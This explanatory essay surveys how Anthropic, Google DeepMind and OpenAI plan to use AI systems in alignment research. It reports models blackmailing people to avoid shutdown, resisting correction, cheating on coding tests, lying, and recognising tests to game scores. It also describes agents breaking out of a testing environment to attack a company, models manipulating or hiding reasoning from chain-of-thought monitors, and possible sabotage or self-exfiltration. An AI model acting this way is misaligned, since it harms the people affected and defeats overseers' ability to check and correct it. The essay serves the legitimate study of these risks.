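# Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's plans for using AI in alignment research

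## What it means for AI systems to do alignment research

AI alignment research is work on getting AI systems to act reliably as their developers intend, and on finding out whether a given system does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, have both said that AI systems will do part of this research, and perhaps eventually most of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a similar plan in 2023.

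Researchers define misalignment differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, defines it fairly narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. This excludes plain mistakes, such as an AI overloading a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An AI that gives people a confident answer it knows to be wrong is misaligned, and more worrying if the answer passes their checks.

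### One project from start to finish

In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike recalls that many 2025 models would, in tests, blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. He also lists a model that cheated on software tests and one that lied a lot. Somebody had to decide that the blackmail deserved attention ahead of other faults.

To measure misalignment, Anthropic uses automated auditing, in which one AI tests another. The auditing model receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to behave badly. A third model reads the transcript and scores it for signs of misalignment. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment that Anthropic has.

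The team addressed this with training data, and Leike credits a colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work. They wrote example responses for the model to imitate and prompts for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and the ones that score well become more likely. They also generated data for the reward model, a separate model that assigns those scores. They then trained on this data and measured again. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released in September 2025) onward, the rate of this kind of misbehavior was essentially zero.

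But a score of zero could mean either that the model no longer blackmails people or that it has learned to recognize a test. The second would be reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Anthropic's researchers looked for this kind of test recognition by examining models' internal workings. They traced much of Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of tests to one training dataset and removed that dataset, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that this awareness has some effect on the scores but explains little of the improvement. Alignment projects tend to end in an informed judgment like this rather than in a number. Someone then has to write up the work, and someone has to decide whether to release the model to the public.

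Other AI research follows much the same steps. *Research acceleration* (2026), a post OpenAI published in September, uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the work of OpenAI's researchers into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. AI has taken on work in some of these phases much faster than in others. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) more work of every type, but high-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

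### Assistance, automation and handover

In AI assistance, AI does parts of the research while people choose the questions and judge the results. The blackmail project is one example. Leike says that by the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of the year. It could also run standard jobs mostly on its own, did the auditing, and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep these tools.

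An automated alignment researcher, a term that goes back to OpenAI's 2023 plan, is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human direction. Suppose the team had told such an agent to lower the blackmail rate without making the model worse at its job, and left it to work for a week. The agent would report a dozen remedies it had devised and tested, with its own account of which worked and why. The team could still read that account, retest the best remedy and discard the rest.

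Handover is the point at which people stop checking the AI's work. For example, an agent reports that the zero is real, based on thousands of transcripts and an analysis that nobody on the team has followed, and the company accepts the report without checking it. Handover therefore depends on what people do, and only indirectly on how good the AI is. A company could hand over to a mediocre system or keep checking an excellent one. It could also hand over gradually, without deciding to. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. As that ratio rises, people will presumably read a smaller share of what the agents produce.

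Leike's goal comes close to handover. He wants a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that "we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. He expects people to be able to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since it falls in their own field, which would give them some basis for that trust at the start. The next step he has in mind, bootstrapping, is harder. An AI system that is already aligned helps to align its more capable successor, which can then do the same for the next one. People may lose track of the work after the early rounds, and an error missed early could carry through to the later ones.

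Two lines of research try to keep people able to judge AI work. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, covers methods for judging work that people cannot judge unaided, usually with help from AI. For instance, one model might point out a flaw in another's argument, so that a person only has to decide whether the flaw is real. Shah and colleagues argue for this approach because they see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, and supervision gets harder as the gap between system and supervisor widens. Weak-to-strong supervision lets researchers study the same difficulty in advance. They train a more capable model with labels from a less capable one, to simulate people supervising an AI smarter than themselves, and usually score the result by a measure called performance gap recovered.

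How far automation can go depends a good deal on the type of task. Lowering the blackmail rate is an outcome-gradable task, meaning that a fixed measure can score the result without expert judgment. Deciding that blackmail matters more than lying is a fuzzy task, one with no reliable score. Choosing a research direction and assessing a conceptual argument are fuzzy too. Even an outcome-gradable task can involve many fuzzy choices. A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out that an agent writing a new codebase makes dozens of them, such as what to plot or which patterns look interesting enough to flag.

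### Why companies want it

Alignment researchers are few, and the systems they study change quickly. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030 and that AI which automates research will speed up further AI development. That would leave very little calendar time to notice a new problem and react, so they write that their approach may involve AI taking on more of the safety work. OpenAI similarly argues in its September post that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

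### Four jobs for human judgment

People's judgment came into the blackmail project at four points, and it did a different job at each.

They chose the question and checked both whether the result was zero and whether that zero was real. Somebody at Anthropic then decided to release the model, a decision that depends on the research and on how much risk the company will accept. A company makes the same kind of decision earlier, when it considers whether to train a more capable model at all.

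The remaining job is setting the standard of good behavior, which is easy to overlook in the blackmail example because almost everyone agrees that blackmail is bad. The standard is less obvious when a model working through a firm's accounts finds signs of fraud. It could alert the police, tell the manager who gave it the task, or carry on. An audit can measure how often the model does each of these, but someone has to decide what the model ought to do before any of them can be scored as misbehavior. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the standard is whatever the developer intends, so it requires a developer with an intention.

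A plan can treat one of these jobs as temporary and another as lasting. A company might expect AI to check results better than people within a few years and still insist that people will always decide on release. These positions are consistent, but anyone who approves a release without being able to check the research behind it is relying on the AI's word. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI says people "still" set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It doesn't promise that people will still do so in March 2028, when it aims to have an automated AI researcher.

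### How much research AI does in late 2026

The most careful public measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The people timed had expertise in the relevant field.

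On November 20, 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. METR's original chart had shown the time horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. The update found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's chart posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. After allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, it found that the doubling time changed by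 less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR also set tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar is presumably somewhat lower than "useful". Evaluation design is the task METR tested that bears most directly on alignment, because alignment researchers design evaluations to detect behavior such as blackmail.

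The companies' internal figures follow a similar pattern. OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Humans had still intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

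METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes a much larger inquiry that looked at Anthropic from the inside. Its main conclusions were that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. In observations from September 23, METR (2026) still thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

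### Which sources commit a company to anything

The evidence about these plans comes from documents that carry very different weight. Company policy carries the most. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what protections it adds when it finds them. Outsiders can hold a company to such a policy, although the company can also rewrite it. A statement in the company's name, like OpenAI's September post, is weaker because it states an intention but sets no procedure. A company's actions can partly make up for that weakness. OpenAI wrote in the post that it would slow or stop work it could not make safe enough, and that summer it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

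A research paper commits its authors to their findings and arguments, but it commits their company to little. The paper by Shah and colleagues is still good evidence of how Google DeepMind thinks about the problem, because it has thirty authors and they write about "our approach". They also call the approach exploratory and expect it to change.

Posts by a research team rank lower still, because teams often publish them quickly and with less review. METR is unusually open about this. It labels its pilot study a note and warns that notes get less review than its research posts and may not reflect the views of METR as a whole. Teams at AI companies publish similar work but don't always include such a warning.

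Leike's personal essay is first-hand and specific, so it is strong evidence of what Anthropic's researchers were doing in 2025. It is weak evidence of the company's commitments, because a personal essay commits only its author. Leike's goal of a model that people can trust more than themselves, for example, is Anthropic's goal only if the company adopts it in its own name.

Outside assessments don't commit any company to anything, and their value depends on what the assessor could see and publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

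## OpenAI's superalignment plan and what became of it

OpenAI published the first version of its plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Under the plan, written by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, AI systems would first learn from people's feedback, then learn to help people give that feedback, and finally learn to do alignment research.

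OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. People preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained this way, to an ordinary language model 100 times its size. But the method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike, Schulman and Wu expected that people would be unable to do this for tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase, where a model might learn to tell them what they want to hear. AI assistants were supposed to help people judge such answers. In one experiment, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who had the comments found 50% more flaws on average.

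The three knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. So they aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and planned to leave much of the search to it. People would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work, which the three believed was substantially easier than producing it.

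They also listed ways the plan could fail. An AI assistant's subtle biases could grow as people relied on it to judge other systems. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless OpenAI had properly aligned it. OpenAI conceded that it would then get little help from its own systems, because it would have to solve most of the alignment problem before using them.

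### Aligning only the first system

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI turned the plan into a project. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The company pledged the effort 20% of the compute (processing power) it had secured so far. To count as a success, according to a footnote, the solution had to come with evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

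Leike and Sutskever wanted the team to use AI to help align a superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are. People would first align an AI of roughly human level, an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of compute to run it at scale, and it would work out how to align something smarter.

Later that month, Leike explained how this would work in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan on Filan's podcast AXRP. He said the automated researchers would probably work out how to align a better version of themselves before starting on superintelligence. Leike still has this bootstrapping in mind at Anthropic. He called the first system a minimal viable product for alignment.

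The inference is attractive because it replaces a problem nobody knows how to approach with one that resembles existing work. It also depends heavily on the first system, because every copy shares that system's faults.

All three steps in the announcement therefore concern the first system:

1. **Training.** People judge the system's work with the help of scalable oversight. The team also studies how a model that has learned from judgments on easier tasks behaves on tasks that nobody can judge.
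2. **Validation.** Automated searches look for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. **Adversarial testing.** The team deliberately trains misaligned models and finds out whether its methods catch them.

Leike told Filan that the team had to be able to distinguish a model that really wants to help with alignment from one that only pretends to, so he didn't want to train models on the validation tests. Passing a test is not independent evidence if the model was trained to pass it. The adversarial tests would show how well a model would have to lie to get through. Leike compared them to paying someone to test a building's security, where the intruder only has to get inside and shake your hand. The model's secret goal would be equally harmless, such as getting a person to say a catchphrase.

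### Which tasks go first

"Human-level" was a loose description. Leike pointed out that language models were already far better than people at translation and recalling facts, but worse at arithmetic, so no model would match a person skill for skill. He pictured AI taking over one type of task at a time from everyone on the team, rather than replacing employees one by one.

He wanted AI to eventually do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If AI does 90% of the work, the same people can get ten times as much done, because they do only the remaining tenth. At 99% they can get 100 times as much done, and at 99.9%, 1,000 times. So most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest. The calculation assumes that the leftover work doesn't grow. But in September 2026, OpenAI expected the least automatable tasks to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort and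 become the bottleneck.

Leike divided the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning engineering, which meant writing experiments, running them and looking at the results. He expected the rest of the industry to automate this anyway, because everyone building AI wants it. The second group was specific to alignment and included deciding which experiment would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. His team's job was to automate these tasks. He thought they mattered a lot because alignment was still "so vague and confusing" that experts disagreed about the most promising directions.

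He was right about the order. Leike's later description of work at Anthropic and OpenAI's figures for 2026 both show that agents took over coding well before planning.

### What people would still check

Filan asked whether OpenAI would still need a human superalignment team once the automated researchers were running. Leike said he would be excited to be replaced, but he wanted people to stay in the loop "somehow", even long after they could no longer follow everything the AI systems were doing. He said some people would still have to understand the systems' work at a high level, though they might not be the people on his team and might need quite different skills.

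Before that point, people could check a random sample of the work. The sample is informative only if the system behaves the same way on work that nobody checks, which is partly why the team studied generalization. In December 2023, the team published a paper on weak-to-strong supervision.

Checking also depends on whether the AI assistants report what they find. Leike described a way to measure this, which his team had tried the year before. The researchers take a good answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train a model to tell the two versions apart, which lets them estimate how much it can detect. Then they ask the model for a written critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. If it picked out the flawed version 90% of the time but mentioned the flaw in only 50% of its critiques, the person relying on it would never hear about many of the problems it can detect.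 Leike called the difference between the two rates the discriminator-critique gap.

Filan worried that people might train the system to find things that only look like problems to humans. An assistant could learn to write critiques that sound right, and the people working with it would then reward those critiques. Leike agreed that this was one of the key things to figure out. He proposed measuring it, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight flagged it. He also thought that people could verify why a flawed version was worse than the original, although he withdrew the term "ground truth" for the result when Filan pressed him. This research program is reasonable, but it still rests on the premise that judging alignment research is easier than doing it. Leike supported that premise mainly by analogy with peer review and choosing a smartphone.

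### Would the first system already be dangerous?

Filan raised a sharper version of an objection that OpenAI had made to its own approach in 2022. Filan said that an automated alignment researcher would have to be creative, make plans and be very good at thinking about misalignment, a combination that sounds dangerous in itself. If OpenAI could align such a system, it was unclear what problems would be left for the system to solve.

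Leike replied that it depends on the order in which AI systems acquire skills, which nobody can settle by argument. He was worried about skill at lying coherently and at self-exfiltration, in which a model breaks through security and copies itself elsewhere. Researchers could measure these skills and compare them with how useful the model was for alignment. The plan could work if models became useful for alignment before they acquired the dangerous skills.

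He also thought that the system wouldn't need long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and combine the results. Filan objected that even choosing the next experiment requires understanding the big picture. Leike answered that people could describe the big picture in the prompt and rate each suggestion immediately, instead of rewarding the model years later for how the project turned out. The system would probably be less capable than one trained on whole projects, but he could accept that because an internal research tool doesn't have to compete in the market.

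Some later evidence on the order in which AI gains skills is discouraging. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in early September 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Some weeks earlier, a swarm of its agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. By OpenAI's own account, its AI was then at the level of a research intern. So the ability to break through security, which a model needs for self-exfiltration, became dangerous while AI still needed people to direct its research. This is much weaker evidence about deception, Leike's other worry. AI is also less restricted to small tasks than before, since some of the intern's tasks amount to a few days' work.

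Filan also asked whether automated researchers would speed up AI in general. Leike said they were bound to, and that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very quickly, was reasonably likely. He gave two reasons why alignment might keep up. Training a large new model takes months, during which people can use the existing one. Alignment is also a much smaller field than the rest of AI research, so if both get the same benefit from automation, alignment gains proportionally more.

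The argument about size works only if "equally" means that both fields get the same amount of AI labor. If automation multiplies each field's output by ten, the smaller field is still just as far behind in proportion. Since AI labor takes compute, alignment's ability to catch up would depend on how much compute it got, so the plan relied on the 20% pledge. Leike made roughly this point when he said the team's strategy was to "turn compute into alignment".

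He gave some version of the plan an 85% chance of aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market where the probability was 15%, though that was for success within four years.

### The end of the team and the dispute over compute

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the group and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams, a change it had begun weeks before.

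When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team, all of whom said that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Most of the six said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, though one said it had existed from the start. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team got only 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

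One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether OpenAI's 20% commitment meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. But the 20% was a share of a fixed total, which Leike had told Filan covered all the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 plus everything on order.

OpenAI later defended itself by describing its compute commitment as company-wide. In the summer of 2024, a group of US senators asked whether the company would honor the commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). Altman answered in an August 1 post, reproduced by NDTV, that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

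The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman. It pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, and although the new team was OpenAI's main bet on that problem, Leike and Sutskever expected many other teams to contribute. But they described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate and additional. Altman's version lets OpenAI count that work toward the 20%, so the company could keep the promise as he states it and still devote very little of the compute to superintelligence alignment.

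Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes his post saying he had done so "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which was close to his work at OpenAI. Schulman and Wu also left OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by late August.

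### OpenAI's goals since 2025

For a while OpenAI discussed the subject in much more general terms. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early March 2025, mentions neither an automated alignment researcher nor a deadline. The company still believes that it can use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, but says "it's not yet proven". It also wants human control at the core of AI development, even as AI surpasses human abilities. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critical response on LessWrong, argues that this assumes AI can remain a "mere tool" indefinitely. Leike had been franker about the difficulty in 2023, when he expected people to stay in control of systems they could no longer really understand.

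OpenAI again set dates for its goals in October 2025. Altman said in a livestream that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, put the second goal more cautiously. They wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that by March 2028, AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research together with its own researchers. They also said that OpenAI will need AI systems working alongside people to make enough progress on alignment.

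In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. The claim is believable, partly because the goal is modest. But the company's figures cover its whole research organization, so we can learn little from them about alignment research in particular.

On the schedule Leike gave Filan, the team would have mostly finished the automated alignment researcher by mid-2026 and solved the whole problem by mid-2027. OpenAI now hopes to have the researcher in March 2028. Leike had allowed for such a delay, saying that if models turned out not to be good enough, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", since the danger would also be further off. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current view. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls for extreme caution and expects AI to drive a growing share of its own development over the next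 few years.

Still, much of the 2023 reasoning reappears in Pachocki's essay. His first priority for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher and iterate with it on the alignment problem. He doubts that people will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". He also writes that being able to validate alignment techniques is arguably more important now than the techniques themselves.

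OpenAI has mainly validated its models by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company tries not to supervise this reasoning during training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Leike kept his validation tests out of training for the same reason. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on this monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out. This is a serious problem for any version of the plan, because the checks are weakening as AI becomes able to do more of the research.

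Kahn finds the essay's argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. Leike had called his own plan "somewhat crazy" for the same reason, though also the best one available. Pachocki adds a limit that the 2023 announcement lacked. He wants companies to scale up their systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI likewise says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

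The biggest change is in what OpenAI is trying to build first. In 2023 it wanted an alignment researcher, and Leike was willing to make that system less capable than it could be so that people could trust it. OpenAI now wants to build a general AI researcher that can also work on alignment. Leike noted the risk in a March 2022 essay, quoted in the critique *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, where he wrote that a system that could do alignment research was plausibly close to one that would speed up AI progress more than alignment. OpenAI is now building something very like that second system because, according to Pachocki, it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier.

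## Anthropic's plan, from AI-assisted supervision to automated researchers

Anthropic has set out its thinking in company statements and in essays by its researchers, more gradually than OpenAI, which announced its plan as a company and set a deadline. The boldest claims about automated alignment research are mostly in the essays. Anthropic has moved in the same direction in its own statements, but has promised less.

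### Using AI to supervise AI

In March 2023, four months before OpenAI announced its superalignment team, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety*, a statement in the company's name. Anthropic wanted AI to help with supervision because it doubted, as OpenAI did, that people could give models enough good feedback. Even where people could judge an answer correctly with enough effort, there might be far too many answers to check. Anthropic did not yet propose to build an automated researcher.

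Anthropic concluded that AI systems would have to "partially supervise themselves or assist humans in their own supervision". A small amount of careful human judgment would then produce a large amount of AI judgment. The company already had one such method, Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a model uses them to judge and correct answers. Anthropic came closest to describing AI as a researcher when it said that making models more honest and easier to correct also lets them assist with alignment research.

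Scalable oversight was one of Anthropic's six research directions. The company spread its effort because it didn't know how hard alignment would be. If alignment was easy, existing methods would be nearly enough. If it was hard but solvable, finding better methods in time could prevent a catastrophe. If it was essentially impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and persuade the world to stop. The company warned that an impossible problem might look like an easy one until very powerful AI existed. This complicates any plan to automate the research, because encouraging reports from an automated researcher would be consistent with either an easy problem or an impossible one.

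Anthropic also proposed process-oriented learning as a way to keep people able to understand what AI systems do. In outcome-oriented learning, a system finds what works by trial and error, and training rewards it for getting the desired result. Process-oriented learning rewards good working methods and gives less weight to results during training. For example, outcome-oriented training might reward a research agent for a better safety score, while process-oriented training would reward it for a well-designed experiment that a researcher could understand. Anthropic argued that human experts would continue to understand the individual steps, because a system would have to justify each step to people before they rewarded it. It thought this might be the most promising way to train safe systems "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities".

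This would have been a strong answer to the worry that people will lose track of the research. But it works only if developers train their models this way, and Anthropic said from the start that it would also study mixtures of the two. Two years later, *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay on Anthropic's alignment research blog, included outcome rewards as an ordinary part of training. Later arguments that people can follow an automated researcher's work therefore rest instead on the premise that the researcher is only about as capable as those people are.

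### Bowman's three chapters

In September 2024 Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published *The Checklist*. It lists what Anthropic, or a company in a similar position, would have to accomplish for the development of superhuman AI to go well. Bowman drew heavily on internal discussions and had permission to publish the result, but he wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few major points. The essay is therefore good evidence of what the company's safety staff were discussing, but much weaker evidence of what they had agreed on.

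Bowman divides the future into three chapters according to what the best models can do. The dividing line is transformative AI, which he defines roughly as AI that could replace people in every job they can do remotely, including AI research.

He expected most of the work to come before that point, in a chapter he called "Preparation". People would have to largely solve alignment for the first systems that could automate big parts of research. The solution didn't have to be perfect, because the company wouldn't yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehavior before it became a global catastrophe. Bowman also wanted safeguards outside the model that would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Researchers would test them on deliberately misaligned models, much as OpenAI had planned to test its methods. He thought this work might be as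 important for safety as conventional alignment research, largely because progress on it seemed easier to measure.

Bowman considered aligning only an in-house research assistant and having experts watch it closely, a shortcut similar to Leike's at OpenAI. He thought this might work but would put the company in "a very delicate situation". He wanted Anthropic to be able to release transformative AI widely and fairly soon, so that other people could benefit and the company could stay in business. That goal makes the task harder, because the alignment methods have to work without experts watching every customer's copy.

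Bowman's middle chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", covers the period when models can do research at a human level and mostly succeed in ways that people can at least loosely follow. The standard becomes much stricter, and by the end of the chapter people need to have "fully, perfectly" solved either the core challenges of alignment or a related problem such as corrigibility, which means getting an AI to accept correction from people. The next systems could quickly undermine the company's safety and security if they were misaligned. Automated researchers would do much of the work, but people would have to understand the situation well enough to be confident in their own assessment of how they were doing.

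That may be harder than it sounds, because the solution has to go from good to perfect just as people go from doing the research to keeping up with it. Bowman said little about how they would keep up. He expected evaluations at this stage to be fast and largely automatic. He also expected models to be capable of some strategic reasoning without writing it down, so they might influence any test they recognized. People would be relying on automated tests to understand the situation as those tests became harder to trust. Bowman also warned that the chapter could end abruptly if AI sped up its own development enough.

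The last chapter, "Life after TAI", has no tasks. It describes a period when models are broadly superhuman and act in ways that people struggle to understand, at a pace people can't match. If people haven't solved the big safety problems by then, they probably can't recover from major errors. Any research problems that remain "will be better addressed by automated systems, leaving us with little left to do". This is Bowman's own prediction, not company policy. He still wanted the major decisions to be made by institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well, not by AI, and he wanted Anthropic to help bring that about. He added that such institutions might not exist yet.

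### Objections to *The Checklist*

Zvi Mowshowitz compared the three chapters to a joke from the cartoon *South Park*, in which gnomes have a business plan that starts with collecting underpants, ends with profit, and has only a question mark in between. He thought that a company following the list would be in a vastly better position than one that didn't, but he couldn't find an explanation of how to solve alignment or a reason to think the list would be enough. The essay seemed to him to treat alignment as a problem people can solve by doing their jobs carefully, and he disagrees.

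In Bowman's defense, he offered a list of goals and never claimed to have a method for reaching all of them. He names plenty of concrete research for the preparation period, such as scalable oversight and understanding models' internal workings. But Mowshowitz is right about the homework period, where the method is whatever the automated researchers come up with. One reader suggested replacing the question marks with synthetic training data, on the theory that alignment generalizes further than capabilities do. That theory would help a lot if it were well established, but whether good behavior carries over to situations nobody has checked is one of the main points in dispute.

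Another commenter on *The Checklist* wanted a clearer end point. This commenter read the plan as solving alignment perfectly and then leaving things to the government, with no research proposal that seemed likely to produce such a solution. The commenter preferred to stop for a while at AI about as capable as the top human experts. Developers would make this AI trustworthy enough to defer to, even on questions where people can't check its answers. They would then aim to have more than three years before they needed to build anything substantially smarter. This explicit plan for handover is demanding, because the AI would have to be good at philosophy and make a real effort even on questions where nobody could tell if it hadn't. Another participant doubted that the US government could enforce such a delay worldwide.

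Another objection concerns what people would do with aligned AI. For the purposes of the essay, Bowman treats alignment as developers being able to confidently steer the systems they deploy. A commenter asked why we should expect developers, or the governments that can coerce them, to steer in a good direction, since power might corrupt them or they might be wrong about difficult philosophical questions. The commenter noted that Bowman leaves these questions to an "outside consensus" or to unnamed institutions, without asking whether either would be capable of answering them well.

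Bowman's modesty here is reasonable, since most people would presumably not want an AI company to decide on its own what counts as harmless, and he says Anthropic would hope to avoid doing so. But his reply doesn't answer the commenter's complaint, which is about competence and speed. If automated researchers can do years of technical work in months, the institutions that decide what AI should be aimed at will have to think much faster than they ever have. Another commenter proposed reserving a place on the checklist for a future argument that the AI will do good things, separate from the argument that it will follow instructions. That would at least make it obvious if nobody was working on the former.

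### Catching failures in the first automated researchers

*Putting up Bumpers* fills in part of what Mowshowitz found missing. It deals with the models that would carry out the first important alignment projects on their own. If these models are well aligned, everything afterwards gets much easier, but if they secretly sabotage the research, people could end up building on corrupted results. The essay argues that anyone is unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. It therefore proposes trial and error, with enough safeguards to catch the errors. The title compares these safeguards to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter.

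Developers would train a model in the usual way and audit it at several points, using many methods. If an audit found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary, change whatever seemed to have caused the problem and try again. They would repeat this until the model appeared aligned, and keep monitoring it after release. Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. It noticed that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks, and reduced the problem by adjusting the training.

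The author was betting that the process would end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that came through it would very likely be aligned. A known weakness is that every round slightly favors models that can get past the audits, whether or not they are aligned. The author thought that with excellent versions of many different audits, developers could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without much damage. With only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. The author also conceded that this approach means largely giving up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety.

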